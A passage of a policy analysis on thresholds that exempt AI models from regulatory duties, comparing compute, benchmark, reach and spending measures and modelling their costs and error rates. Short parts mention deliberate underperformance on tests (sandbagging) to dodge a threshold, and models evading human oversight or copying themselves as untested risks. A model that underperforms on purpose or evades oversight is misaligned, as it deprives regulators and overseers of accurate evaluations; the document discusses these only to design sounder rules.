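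The evidence above concerns general capability, whereas a safe harbour threshold is supposed to sort models by danger. *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models* (Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren, 2025), another Joint Research Centre study, relies on earlier research in which three underlying factors explained 97% of the variation in models' benchmark results. A capability measure built from those factors rose by a similar amount with each tenfold increase in compute. But the factors reflected general knowledge, reasoning and programming, and there is much less evidence on whether compute predicts a model's ability to help make a biological weapon or evade human control. Hobbhahn and colleagues also note that capability depends greatly on the quality of the training data, which a FLOP count does not measure.

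### Adjusting compute for better algorithms

Effective compute is meant to correct part of this weakness. It is the compute a developer would have needed to reach the same performance without the improvements in algorithms. Suppose Model A's methods need only a fifth of the compute that Model B's methods need to reach the same performance. Measured by Model B's methods, Model A's 5 × 10^24 FLOP becomes an effective compute of 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP. That is more than Model B's 2 × 10^25 FLOP and above a threshold of 10^25 FLOP.

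The factor of five is hard to establish because researchers have not agreed on how to measure performance or at what stage of development to measure it. If the measure is the model's error in predicting data, Heim and Koessler think effective compute is no better a guide to risk than ordinary compute. If it is a benchmark, effective compute has the same flaws as the benchmark. Checking the figure could also reveal a company's algorithmic progress to its rivals. Heim and Koessler therefore advise regulators not to use effective compute for now, although a company can sensibly use it internally to decide when in training to run its tests.

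### Benchmark scores

Measuring what the model can do would be more direct. Hobbhahn and colleagues propose using a basket of existing benchmarks, which are standardised sets of questions or tasks with a fixed scoring method. They suggest benchmarks for scientific and general knowledge, mathematics, programming and machine-learning engineering. The regulator would collect the scores of many models (more than 30 in their worked example) and apply principal component analysis, a statistical method that finds the weighting of the scores that best captures how the models differ overall. It would then compare each new model's weighted score with that of a reference model. Hobbhahn and colleagues use GPT-4o as an example but leave the actual choice to the regulator.

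Benchmark scores take little work to collect by the standards of evaluation, because developers typically run the benchmarks anyway. They also reflect improvements in algorithms and data, which a FLOP count does not. But they are unavailable until the developer has trained the model, and four problems make them less reliable than they look.

One problem with benchmarks is that they saturate. Once every new model scores near the maximum, a benchmark no longer separates them. A 90% threshold is useless as a screen when all current models score above 95%, and the rule-maker has little room to raise it. Hobbhahn and colleagues recommend reviewing the benchmarks, the thresholds and the reference model every six months. This would keep the screen useful but leave developers less certain what the threshold will be when their model is ready.

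Contamination occurs when a benchmark's questions end up in a model's training data, so that the model partly remembers the answers. *Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) notes that OpenAI, in its technical report on GPT-4, said it had used data from two mathematics benchmarks in training. Contamination raises scores, so it causes false alarms on benchmarks that measure capability, where weak models look strong, and misses on benchmarks that measure good behaviour, where badly behaved models look well behaved.

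A developer can also make a model do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Developers have little reason to do this on an ordinary commercial benchmark, but a legal threshold that rewards low scores gives them one. Hobbhahn and colleagues include countermeasures in their proposal and suggest the regulator may need private benchmarks that developers cannot train on.

The most serious problem for a safety rule is that benchmarks can leave some important risks untested. Prandi and colleagues studied 194,955 questions from six benchmarks, five of them in common use by leading developers and one a newer set written by experts. They had a language model match each question to the capabilities and tendencies that the EU's Code of Practice lists for developers to consider, and checked the method against 597 questions labelled by human experts. On average, 61.6% of the relevant questions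 in a benchmark tested whether the model made things up, 31.2% tested whether it performed reliably, and about 7% covered all the other capabilities and tendencies. No question tested whether a model could evade human oversight, copy itself or carry out AI research on its own.

The result applies to popular general-purpose benchmarks. Prandi and colleagues left out pure coding and mathematics tests, and companies and government institutes use more specialised tests for dangerous abilities. By 2026, more of these specialised tests were public. Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026), in *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence*, assembled 19 benchmarks to cover the code's four main risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. They test each model on the original questions but score it only on reworded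 versions and simulated work situations, because it may have seen the originals before. Coverage is still uneven. An independent rater judged that 83% of a sample of altered questions still tested the same harm.

A safety score can also largely reflect a model's general capability. Prandi and colleagues cite research which found that general capability and scale often explain high scores on safety benchmarks. A threshold that exempted models with high safety scores could then favour the most capable models, which most need checking.

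### Comparing a model with one already judged

A rule-maker who uses a reference model doesn't have to say what score is dangerous in absolute terms. Hobbhahn and colleagues use the comparison to find models that match or exceed the frontier. The Code of Practice instead uses it to spare developers some of the work on models that are no riskier than an accepted one.

Comparing a new model with a reference model is a natural way to assess a family of similar models, because most of the work on one still applies to the next. But if the developer wrongly judged the reference model to be safe, the mistake carries over to every model that qualifies by comparison. The comparison also covers only the properties that somebody tests, so two models may score the same on ten benchmarks and still differ in an ability that none of them measures.

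### Number of users and type of data

A rule-maker can use the number of users to estimate how much damage a fault could do. A model that gives wrong medical advice to 50 million people is a bigger problem than the same model with 500 users. CADE's *EU researchers propose reach as a new measure of systemic risk* describes another Joint Research Centre study, which proposes using a model's reach as an indicator under the AI Act. The Act already lets the Commission consider reach, and presumes that a model has a high impact on the EU market if it has at least 10,000 registered business users.

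User numbers are a poor guide to other dangers. A single attacker can misuse a model to make a weapon, and a thief can steal a model before it has any users. Developers can also only guess user numbers before release. Developers of openly published models may never know them, because anyone can download the model and run it privately. Bommasani and colleagues suggest that sites that host these models could report downloads or queries instead. User numbers are therefore a better trigger for duties that start after release, such as monitoring and incident reporting, than for tests that should come before it.

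Setting thresholds by type of training data can catch specialised models that a general threshold would miss. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, since rescinded, set its reporting threshold at 10^26 FLOP for most models but at 10^23 FLOP for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. As of July 2024, no developer had officially reported a model above the general threshold, but researchers estimated that one model had exceeded the biological threshold.

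Heim and Koessler are unsure whether a compute threshold makes sense for biological models, because it needs a strong relationship between compute and risk, which researchers have not established in biology. Heim and Koessler distinguish language models trained on a great deal of biological data, for which a threshold might work, from specialised tools such as AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Data quality matters much more for the specialised tools, which also need roughly a hundred times less compute than general-purpose models. A threshold low enough to catch the dangerous tools would therefore cover a great many laboratories.

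Outsiders may also struggle to check a model's training data. Heim and Koessler rate the amount and quality of training data as moderately to highly verifiable, but Bommasani and colleagues say that even the size of a dataset may be impossible to observe without access to it. If a threshold applies to models trained on "mainly biological" data, a developer could add ordinary text until the biological share fell below half. The rule-maker can avoid this by basing the threshold on the absolute amount of biological data.

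### Regulating the company instead of the model

If no property of a model is a good guide to its risk, a rule-maker can base the threshold on the developer instead. Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argued for this in a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank. The threshold would be something like the company's annual spending on AI research and development. A company above it would have duties covering its overall risk management, while all the models of a company below it would qualify for the safe harbour.

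The development of GPT-5 supports using a spending threshold. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI probably used more total compute, including experiments, to develop GPT-5 than GPT-4.5, although the final training run was smaller. OpenAI's projected spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025. A spending threshold would have captured this increase, which a threshold on training compute would have missed. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* adds that, according to media reports, most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than to training released models or serving customers.

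A company threshold also avoids arguments about what counts as a new model. Erben and colleagues observe that developers now update their models so often that it is hard to tell a new one from a modified one. Some of the danger also arises inside the company before a model is released, for instance when employees use it or thieves try to steal it.

Bommasani and colleagues are sceptical of the usual measures of company size. DeepSeek, a small Chinese company, built a highly influential model, and OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI may also count as fairly small by headcount. Large firms in other industries that are only experimenting with AI would face duties meant for frontier developers. Counting only spending on AI would address the problem with large firms, but not the problem of small companies like DeepSeek building influential models.

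The objection gets stronger as abilities spread. Epoch AI estimates that the abilities of the best models are likely to be widely available, without restrictions, in less than a year, partly through open models that run on a personal computer. A company threshold would then cover the first model with a dangerous ability and exempt most of the later ones. Covering the first is still useful, because its developer's tests give everyone else warning. But a company threshold can't replace a model threshold where the danger comes from the model being in circulation. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) lists which companies the law should cover among the design choices California still faces as it implements SB 53.

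### Combining measures

Since each measure fails on different models, a rule-maker can use two or more together. Under a strict rule, a model qualifies only if it is on the safe side of every threshold, while under a lenient rule any one is enough.

A hypothetical screen uses compute and a set of capability tests. Compute misses 20% of dangerous models and raises a false alarm on 30% of harmless ones. The tests miss 10% and raise a false alarm on 20%. If the two make their mistakes independently, a screen that flags a model when either measure does will miss 2% of dangerous models and raise a false alarm on 44% of harmless ones. A screen that requires both to flag the model will miss 28% and raise a false alarm on 6%.

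| Rule for qualifying | Dangerous models missed | Harmless models that fail to qualify |
|---|---|---|
| Below the compute line | 20% | 30% |
| Below the test line | 10% | 20% |
| Below both lines (all must hold) | 0.2 × 0.1 = 2% | 1 − 0.7 × 0.8 = 44% |
| Below either line (any one suffices) | 1 − 0.8 × 0.9 = 28% | 0.3 × 0.2 = 6% |

The strict rule nearly eliminates misses and more than doubles the tests' false alarms. The lenient rule does the reverse. Which is better depends on how much worse a miss is than an unnecessary evaluation.

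Assuming that the compute threshold and the tests fail independently is optimistic. A small model that depends on long reasoning would fall below the compute threshold, and the tests would also miss it if the testers gave it little time to think. If every dangerous model that the tests miss also falls below the compute threshold, the strict rule misses 10% of dangerous models instead of 2%. Combining measures that fail for different reasons is therefore better than adding a second benchmark similar to the first.

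An "any one suffices" rule can impose duties as well as exempt systems from them. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) proposes placing each AI system in the highest tier that any one of four criteria indicates. One bad result is enough to trigger the full duties, so the rule is strict for anyone hoping to avoid them. A high compute figure can raise a system's tier, but a low one can't reduce it.

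Heim and Koessler's two-stage filter is a lenient rule for requiring safeguards. It exempts a model that is below the compute threshold, or that is above it but passes the tests that follow. In the example, the filter would miss 28% of dangerous models, more than the compute threshold alone would. The tests can remove false alarms but cannot catch a dangerous model below the threshold, because nobody tests it. The filter's advantage is that developers test fewer models. If 10 models in 100 cross the threshold, they test 10 instead of 100.

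To cover models that a compute threshold misses, the law needs a second way to include them that does not depend on compute. In the EU, the Commission can designate models itself, and a scientific panel can alert it to those that may pose systemic risk. California has no equivalent, and its thresholds are also lenient, because a developer below either the compute or the revenue threshold avoids the heavier duties. A company like DeepSeek could therefore build a frontier model without being subject to them.

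Hobbhahn and colleagues screen models with two rules. The first is lenient and exempts a model that does badly on a single benchmark. The second takes a weighted average of the remaining models' scores. The screen reduces the amount of testing, but the first rule could exempt a model that is poor at mathematics and excellent at breaking into computers. An average has a similar weakness, because weak results elsewhere can hide a strong one.

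Emmerson and colleagues' dashboard gives each model a safety score out of 100, and users can switch between the average over all versions of a question and the worst result on each question. Across 18 models, scores fell by 14 to 37 points when the worst result replaced the average. A model with an average of 70 could therefore pass a threshold of 60 under one rule and, with the same answers, fail it badly under the other.

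The weights can also change which model ranks higher. The dashboard combines a model's safety score s with a measure of its general capability c, both out of 100, as s^(1−w) × (100 − c)^w, where w is the weight on capability. Suppose one model has a safety score of 80 and a capability of 50, and another has 60 and 20. With no weight on capability, their combined scores are 80 and 60. With equal weights, they are about 63 and 69, so the second model ranks higher. A rule-maker who adopts a combined score has to fix w in the rule, or the developer will choose the value that suits its model.

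## Working out the saving and setting the line

Once a rule-maker has chosen a measure, it has to set a threshold. The right threshold depends on what the checks cost and how much harm they prevent. The cost is easier to estimate, although most published figures are for products such as hiring software and are of little use for frontier models.

### What the AI Act was expected to cost

Renda, Arroyo and colleagues (2021) made the most detailed estimate in *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence*, which the European Commission ordered while drafting the AI Act. The draft had no separate duties for general-purpose models, so the figures cover only high-risk systems. The team listed the activities each requirement would involve and estimated the time for each using standard tables from Germany's Federal Statistical Office. They then presented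 the results to experts and companies in two workshops.

Their example is an AI product that cost €170,000 to develop.

| Item | Estimate | When the company pays |
|---|---|---|
| Training data requirements | €2,763 | Every year, for each product |
| Documents and record-keeping | €4,390 | Every year, for each product |
| Information for users | €3,627 | Every year, for each product |
| Human oversight | €7,764 | Every year, for each product |
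| Robustness and accuracy | €10,733 | Every year, for each product |
| Outside examination of the product | €16,800–23,000 | At certification, for each product |
| Setting up a quality management system | €193,000–330,000 | Once for the whole company |
| Running the quality management system | €71,400 | Every year, for the whole company |

The first five items add up to €29,277, about 17% of the development cost. Renda and colleagues expected the total to be about 36% lower by 2025, because companies would have done some of the work anyway and would get quicker at the rest. They left out fees for outside lawyers and consultants, which vary too much between companies. They also warned that certifiers were scarce and struggled to quote a price before anybody had defined the tests.

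Documents and user information together make up only about a quarter of the €29,277. A safe harbour that shortens the paperwork but keeps the testing therefore saves much less than one that removes both.

These figures led to a public argument in July 2021. Benjamin Mueller's *How Much Will Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe* (2021), published by the Center for Data Innovation, estimated that the Act would cost €31 billion over five years, that a small firm with one high-risk system could pay up to €400,000, and that AI investment would fall by almost 20%. CEPS, the think tank that had led the Commission's study, replied in *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021) that Mueller had probably multiplied the 17% by all AI investment. CEPS said the figure applied only to high-risk systems, about a tenth of the total, and only to companies that met none of the requirements already.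 Counting only high-risk systems would reduce €31 billion to about €3 billion.

CEPS traced the €400,000 to the quality management system by adding the highest set-up cost to a year's upkeep. A company that already has such a system does not pay this again. Mueller had a better case here, because many start-ups have no such system. According to ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is 'High Risk'* (2021), Commission staff had left this cost out of their own impact assessment because, they said, most companies making AI systems already had such a system and including the cost would be "misleading".

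The two sides disagreed mostly about how many products the law would cover, and neither objected to the cost per product. Mueller himself said that the debate depended on what fraction of AI systems would count as high-risk. The total cost of a law like this depends at least as much on where the threshold is set as on what each duty costs.

All these figures are compliance costs. The UK government's *Evidence to support the analysis of impacts for artificial intelligence governance* points out that the 2021 study covered only compliance costs, leaving out effects such as higher prices for customers, a heavier burden on small firms and changes in public trust.

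### What the Omnibus was expected to save

The Omnibus of 2026 offers a check in the other direction, because the European Commission had to estimate what companies would save if it relaxed the Act. In its November 2025 proposal, it estimated the saving at €297 million to €433 million a year, and the *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025) sets out the arithmetic. The Commission did no impact assessment because it considered the changes technical and saw no real alternatives to compare.

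| Proposed change | Estimated saving a year | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| No duty on companies to train staff in AI | €222.75 million | €1,000 for each of 222,750 companies |
| High-risk duties delayed until technical standards exist | €68–204 million | 34% of yearly compliance and verification costs |
| Supervision of some systems moved to the EU's AI Office | €3.7 million | 62 fewer officials |
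| Shorter documentation for small mid-caps | €2.5 million | €2,000 for each of 1,250 companies |
| No registration for systems exempt under Article 6(3) | €148,500 | €100 for each of 1,485 companies |

Only the last two rows resemble the relief a safe harbour threshold gives, and together they make up less than 1% of the total. Most of the saving comes from staff training, for which the €1,000 figure is the Commission's guess at an average.

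Some of the other figures are doubtful. The Commission started from 38,000 small mid-caps and assumed that 41% use AI, a third of those develop it, and a tenth of those are affected. That gives about 520 companies, not 1,250, and a saving of about €1 million. The 34% came from a survey in which 40% of companies gave no figure. It matches the average only if those companies expected no increase. Among the companies that answered, the average would be about 57%, which would make the saving from the delay larger.

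These are also estimates for the proposal, which the legislators changed. They kept the registration of exempt systems, so most of the €148,500 may never have been saved. In *Simpler digital rules to help EU businesses grow* (2025), the Commission claims its whole package of digital reforms will save up to €5 billion by 2029, but very little of that has to do with AI thresholds.

### Frontier models and outside audits

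There is much less evidence on the duties that thresholds on frontier models remove. There is no good public estimate for California's SB 53, Illinois' SB 315 or the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice.

*Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic* (Rinehart, 2025) gives the one independent estimate of the cost of complying with New York's RAISE Act. Rinehart had leading language models read the bill and estimate how many hours a frontier developer would need to comply. The estimates were 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year and 280 to 1,600 in each later year. At an assumed $150 an hour, the first year would cost about $160,000 to $420,000, which is less than 0.1% of annual revenue for a company at the $500 million line.

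This is weak evidence because it rests on a language model's guesses about workload rather than measurements. Rinehart, a critic of the bill, took the wide range as a sign of how unpredictable the law was. His earlier article, *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (2025), compared the same method with official estimates. The models' estimates were often close to the official ones but had higher costs in later years.

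The estimate is also for the June 2025 version of the bill, which never took effect. That version covered models that cost at least $100 million to train and required regular outside audits. The final law does not require those audits, and National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026) explains that legislators agreed to replace the training-cost test with the revenue line. The final version, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in March 2026, is closer to California's law, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), although developers must report an incident within 72 hours in New York and within 15 days in California.

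A company subject to both laws can write one safety framework and run one reporting process that meets the shorter deadline, so it does not pay the full cost of compliance twice. Its separate costs for New York are smaller, such as the registration scheme listed in the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026). A developer that is exempt in one state but covered in another therefore saves very little. Bommasani and colleagues call harmonisation between states critical to reducing the burden on developers.

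Outside audits probably cost more than paperwork, but nobody outside the companies knows the price. Brundage and colleagues write that developers usually give assessors access under individually negotiated contracts whose terms are rarely public. Their paper distinguishes four levels of audit. At the lowest level, which is the best that auditors currently do, the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides. At the next, the auditor sees more confidential information and examines the company as a whole. The two highest levels are not yet feasible. The cost of an annual audit in Illinois could vary widely with how deeply the auditors have to look.

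The computing for a test can be fairly cheap. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) uses a simulated attack on a company network in which the model can process 100 million tokens, or fragments of text, per attempt. Ten attempts would use up to a billion tokens, costing up to €5,000 at a hypothetical price of €5 per million. Specialists also have to build the test, get the model to perform at its best and interpret the results, and there is no good public figure for their time.

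### What one exemption saves

The average cost of complying can overstate what a threshold saves. By Renda and colleagues' figures, a company with one high-risk product pays about €101,000 a year, of which €71,400 is for running the quality management system. If that product became exempt, the company would save the whole amount. A company with ten such products pays about €36,000 a year for each, but would save only €29,277 if one became exempt, because it would still need the system for the other nine. Similarly, a frontier developer with another model over the line would still need its company-wide safety framework, and possibly its annual audit, so a threshold saves the most for a company with no other models over the line.

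Developers pay most of these costs directly, including the auditors' fees. Brundage and colleagues want alternatives explored urgently, because auditors have a reason to please whoever pays them. Regulators also pay for every model they supervise. The Commission expected to need 50 more officials to enforce the Act on at least 230 AI systems and up to 100 others inside large online platforms. If each official cost €60,000 a year, the figure it assumed for national authorities, that would be roughly €9,000 a year per system, or less if the officials also handle the hundreds of smaller systems the Commission mentions.

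A rule-maker has to weigh the saving against the cost of proving that a model qualifies. A developer who tracks its compute anyway can produce a FLOP count for almost nothing. The Commission estimated that registering a system exempt under Article 6(3) would take two and a half hours at €40 an hour, which gives the €100 figure. That figure excludes the assessment the provider has to write first, and there is no good estimate of what the assessment costs. A screen made of capability tests costs more, because the developer has to run them on every model, including those that turn out to be exempt.

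### When a safe harbour pays

Suppose that a rule-maker can either review every model or screen every model and review only those that fail to qualify. Seven quantities decide which is better:

- R is the cost of reviewing one model.
- k is the cost of screening one model.
- q is the share of models that are dangerous.
- a is the false-alarm rate, the share of harmless models that fail to qualify.
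- b is the miss rate, the share of dangerous models that qualify.
- s is the share of a dangerous model's harm that review prevents.
- H is the harm a dangerous model causes without review.

The screen excuses the harmless models that pass it and the dangerous models that it misses. The share of all models excused is therefore

c = (1 − q)(1 − a) + qb.

Reviewing every model costs R per model. With the safe harbour, every model costs k and each model that is not excused costs a further R, so the average cost per model is k + (1 − c)R. The saving per model is therefore cR − k.

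The safe harbour also adds harm. A dangerous model causes (1 − s)H if somebody reviews it and H if nobody does, so each miss adds sH. A randomly chosen model is both dangerous and missed with probability qb. The safe harbour is better than reviewing every model when

cR − k > q·b·s·H.

This example uses purely illustrative figures. A review costs €1 million and a screen costs €50,000. 2% of models are dangerous, and each of these causes €1 billion of harm if nobody reviews it. A review would prevent 80% of that harm. The screen raises a false alarm on 20% of harmless models.

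If the screen misses 5% of dangerous models, it excuses 78.5% of all models from review. Out of 1,000 models, 20 are dangerous and one of those escapes review. The safe harbour is slightly worse than reviewing every model, because it saves €735 million across the 1,000 models but allows €800 million of harm from the one missed model that a review would have prevented.

If the screen misses only 2%, the saving is almost unchanged at €0.734 million, but the added harm falls to €0.32 million. The safe harbour is now better by about €0.41 million a model. If writing the rule cost €4 million, the net benefit from ten models would cover it.

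Rearranging the condition gives the highest miss rate that a rule-maker can accept:

b* = [(1 − q)(1 − a)R − k] / [q(sH − R)].

With these figures, b* is about 4.6%. The next table changes one figure at a time.

| Change | Highest acceptable miss rate |
|---|---|
| None | 4.6% |
| Harm is €10 billion | 0.46% |
| Harm is €100 million | 46% |
| 5% of models are dangerous | 1.8% |
| 1% of models are dangerous | 9.3% |
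| Review prevents 40% of the harm | 9.2% |
| Review costs €5 million | 24% |
| Review costs €200,000 | 0.67% |
| False alarms on 50% of harmless models | 2.8% |
| No false alarms | 5.8% |

False alarms have little effect on the acceptable miss rate. Eliminating them raises it only from 4.6% to 5.8%, whereas making the harm ten times larger cuts it to a tenth of its value.

The screen also has to be much cheaper than the review. If a review cost €60,000 and the screen still cost €50,000, the safe harbour would lose money even if it never missed a dangerous model, because it would save only about €47,000 in reviews. For products like Renda and colleagues' example, whose duties cost €29,277 a year, only a screen like a short form or a compute count makes sense.

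Reviewing every model is a demanding baseline, and often nobody would do it. If the real alternative is no review, the screen with a 5% miss rate is easily worth having. Reviewing the models it flags prevents €15.2 million of harm per model on average and costs about €0.27 million. A rule-maker should therefore say which alternative it has in mind, because the same threshold can look slightly worse than reviewing every model and far better than reviewing none.

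### The weakest inputs

R and k are the best-known quantities in the formula, and even they are poorly known for frontier models. The other inputs are worse.

The miss rate is probably the weakest estimate of all. To be 95% confident that it is below 4.6%, evaluators would have to try the screen on 64 models known to be dangerous and catch every one. If the harm is €10 billion, they would need about 650. There are nowhere near that many dangerous models to test on, and if 2% of models are dangerous, evaluators would have to examine about 3,200 to find 64. Any value a rule-maker uses for b is therefore partly a judgement about how good the test is.

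The harm H is an average over outcomes that differ enormously. Most dangerous models might cause little damage, while one in a hundred causes a disaster that accounts for nearly all of the average. A legislature that gives disasters more weight than the average does would need to use a larger H. If people could get the same help from another available model, H should be smaller, since only the additional harm counts.

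When reviews are poor, the share they prevent, s, is low, which makes skipping them easier to justify. A regulator with weak reviewers could therefore use the formula to defend a lax threshold, when the better response might be to improve the reviews.

The formula also gives a euro of saving and a euro of harm equal weight, regardless of who receives the saving or suffers the harm. In practice the developer keeps most of the saving and other people suffer most of the harm. A developer that chose its own threshold and faced no liability would count only the saving. The formula leaves out the cost of delaying a useful model during review, and including it would favour the safe harbour. It also assumes that developers do not change their models to pass the screen, although a profitable exemption gives them a reason to.

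### Deriving a line from expected harm

So far we have treated each model as either dangerous or harmless. Real models are dangerous to different degrees, so a rule-maker has to decide how much harm is too much and find the test score that corresponds to that level. Anterola and colleagues propose a way to do this for misuse in cyberattacks and biological weapons.

Their motive is that companies' own thresholds are hard to compare. Google DeepMind's cyber threshold refers to additional expected harm at a severe scale, while OpenAI's describes abilities, such as automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. Anthropic dropped its cyber category in February 2026. By their account, as a result of these differences, OpenAI added safeguards for GPT-5.5 in April 2026, while Anthropic's Mythos Preview did better on the same cyber test but crossed no threshold because Anthropic had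 none for cyber.

The method begins with the different ways that attackers cause harm, such as phishing or ransomware. For each one, the expected harm in a year is

N × P × h,

where N is the number of attempts, P the chance that an attempt succeeds and h the harm when it does. The calculation is done twice, with and without help from the AI model, and the difference is the harm that the model adds.

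For example, suppose criminals make 1,000 ransomware attempts a year, 5% succeed and each success costs the victim €2 million. The expected harm is €100 million a year. If a model lets them make 1,500 attempts and raises the success rate to 8%, the expected harm rises to €240 million, so the model adds €140 million.

An attack usually has several stages that must all work, so its chance of success is the product of the chances at each stage, given success at the earlier ones. An attack with five stages that each succeed 80% of the time succeeds 33% of the time. This matters especially for biological weapons, where some stages depend on materials and laboratory skill. If one physical stage works only 1% of the time, a model that only supplies information cannot raise the total above 1%. But if attackers have several possible routes through a stage, their chance of getting through is higher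 than for any single route.

The next step is to adjust for how the developer releases the model. Anterola and colleagues give public access through the developer's servers a harm factor of 1. Access for vetted customers has a lower factor, and a model that anyone can download can have a higher one, since users can remove its safeguards. In the example, if the rule-maker tolerated €50 million of added harm, public release would exceed the limit, and restricted access would be acceptable only if it cut exposure to about 36% of the public level.

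The release factor also affects the break-even formula. Suppose that public release of a dangerous model would cause €10 billion of harm, and that restricting access would cut the harm to 1.5% of that, or €150 million. The highest acceptable miss rate then rises from 0.46% to about 31%. A rule-maker could justify a much looser screen for models with restricted access, provided somebody checks that the restrictions work.

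For their actual estimate, Anterola and colleagues start from global cybercrime losses of about $500 billion a year and calculate that public access to a model as capable as Mythos Preview would add $67.9 billion a year. They use the $1 billion in SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk as a reference point. To keep the added losses below that, a developer would have to reduce exposure to about 1.5% of the public level.

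These numbers are much less reliable than they look. The estimate of global losses ranges from $100 billion to $1 trillion, and the researchers chose the release factors and the effects of AI assistance themselves. They left out the help AI gives defenders, which they think is most developed against common crimes such as phishing, the source of 73% of the added harm. The statute's $1 billion also refers to a single incident, while their figure is a yearly total of many small ones.

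They argue only that the conclusion about public access is robust. If global losses are at the low end of the range and defenders neutralise all the common crimes, about $3.7 billion of added harm remains, still over the limit. But this depends on their assumptions about how much AI helps the more skilled attackers.

Their proposed line, which is not based on the dollar figures, requires stronger safeguards once a model completes the whole 32-step simulated network attack under fixed conditions. They justify it on the grounds that no model had done so before 2026. GPT-5.5 then succeeded in 2 of 10 attempts and Mythos Preview in 6 of 10. They argue that a rule-maker can defend the difference between never succeeding and sometimes succeeding more easily than a figure such as 5%.

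Models do better with a larger token budget, and the improvement had not levelled off at 100 million tokens. A developer could therefore get a reassuring result by giving the model a small budget, so the rule fixes the budget and the number of attempts.

Anterola and colleagues require the lower end of a confidence interval for the success rate to be above zero, so that one lucky attempt cannot decide the outcome. However, the kind of interval they chose always has a lower end above zero after a single success. For 1 success in 10 attempts, it is about 0.25%. Their rule therefore flags a model the first time it succeeds, which is defensible for a safety rule but still lets one lucky attempt decide the outcome.

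The larger problem is that a dangerous model could qualify for the safe harbour by chance. A model that succeeds in 5% of attempts has a 60% chance of failing all 10 and so qualifying. With 50 attempts, the chance falls to about 8%.

For biological weapons, Anterola and colleagues conclude that there is too little evidence to support any number. Existing tests mostly measure knowledge, and there is no agreed test for the later stages of an attack. For the automation of AI research, they look for a model that breaks the recent trend in the rate of AI progress instead of using expected harm.

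How much harm to tolerate is still a political decision. Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, propose separating that decision from the measurement. A public authority would first set an acceptable probability of failure and the conditions under which it applies. A statistical test would then put an upper bound on the system's real failure rate, and the system would pass if that bound was low enough. They point to aviation, where the probability that a critical function such as flight control fails must be no more than one in a billion per hour, and say that no major AI framework has set a comparable figure.

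The test covers random faults, such as a car's braking system misreading a slightly altered image. It does not cover attackers who look for a weakness, so it cannot give the miss rate for a misuse threshold. Separating out the value judgement in a threshold is still useful, because the public can then see it.

### What a safety margin does to both errors

Because tests are inaccurate, rule-makers often set the cut-off below the level they think is dangerous. The gap between the two is the safety margin.

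Suppose evaluators score models out of 100 on a dangerous ability and think danger begins at about 65. Harmless models score 50 on average and dangerous ones 80. In both groups the scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10, so about two-thirds of scores are within 10 points of the group's average. The other figures are the same as in the earlier example. The last two columns show how much better or worse the safe harbour is than reviewing every model, in millions of euros per model.

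| Margin | Cut-off | False alarms | Misses | Net benefit if harm is €1 billion | Net benefit if harm is €10 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 65 | 6.7% | 6.7% | −0.20 | −9.82 |
| 5 | 60 | 16% | 2.3% | +0.41 | −2.87 |
| 10 | 55 | 31% | 0.62% | +0.53 | −0.37 |
| 15 | 50 | 50% | 0.13% | +0.42 | +0.22 |
| 20 | 45 | 69% | 0.02% | +0.25 | +0.22 |

With no margin, the safe harbour costs more than it saves in both cases. The first few points of margin are worth adding because they remove most of the misses for a modest number of extra reviews. Later points cost more and prevent less harm. With harm at €1 billion, widening the margin from 10 to 15 points adds about €0.19 million in reviews per model and prevents only about €0.08 million of harm.

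The best cut-off is the score at which a review costs as much as the harm it is expected to prevent. Reviewing a model costs R and prevents an expected harm of p·s·H, where p is the probability that a model with that score is dangerous. The rule-maker should therefore excuse models for which p is below R/(sH). In the example, where the harm is €1 billion, that limit is 0.125%, or one model in 800, which corresponds to a score of about 56. If the harm is €10 billion, the limit is one in 8,000 and the cut-off is about 48. A safe harbour can pass the break-even test even if its cut-off is badly placed. When the harm is €1 billion, the 5-point margin passes comfortably, but a 9-point margin would be better.

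A margin protects only against the kind of error assumed in setting it. Suppose 3% of dangerous models score like harmless ones because the test does not cover what makes them dangerous. With a 10-point margin, the miss rate is then about 2.7% instead of 0.62%. With a 20-point margin, the miss rate is still about 0.9%, and 69% of harmless models fail to qualify.

A more accurate test reduces both false alarms and missed dangerous models. If better testing narrowed the spread of scores from 10 points to 7, a 10-point margin would give false alarms on 24% of harmless models and miss about 0.02% of dangerous ones. With the less accurate test, it takes a 20-point margin to miss so few. The rule-maker could therefore excuse far more harmless models without accepting more risk, as long as the test covers the relevant danger.

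## Testing whether a model qualifies

To find out whether a model qualifies under a compute threshold, a developer has to do little more than add up the FLOP. If the threshold is based on test scores, someone has to choose the tests, get the model to do its best on them and allow for error in the results. The EU's Code of Practice lets a developer compare a new model with an accepted one. METR, a US non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, uses fixed scores instead in its template policy, *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*.

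### The Code of Practice's comparison

The comparison is in Appendix 2 to the Safety and Security chapter of the European Commission's code. Companies can use it if they have signed the chapter and their model counts as posing systemic risk. The Commission's web page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 organisations that have signed the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI has signed only the safety chapter, and Meta is not on the list.

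The developer starts by finding a safe reference model. It makes the choice separately for each systemic risk, so a model can be a reference for biological weapons but not for cyberattacks. A reference model has to meet three conditions:

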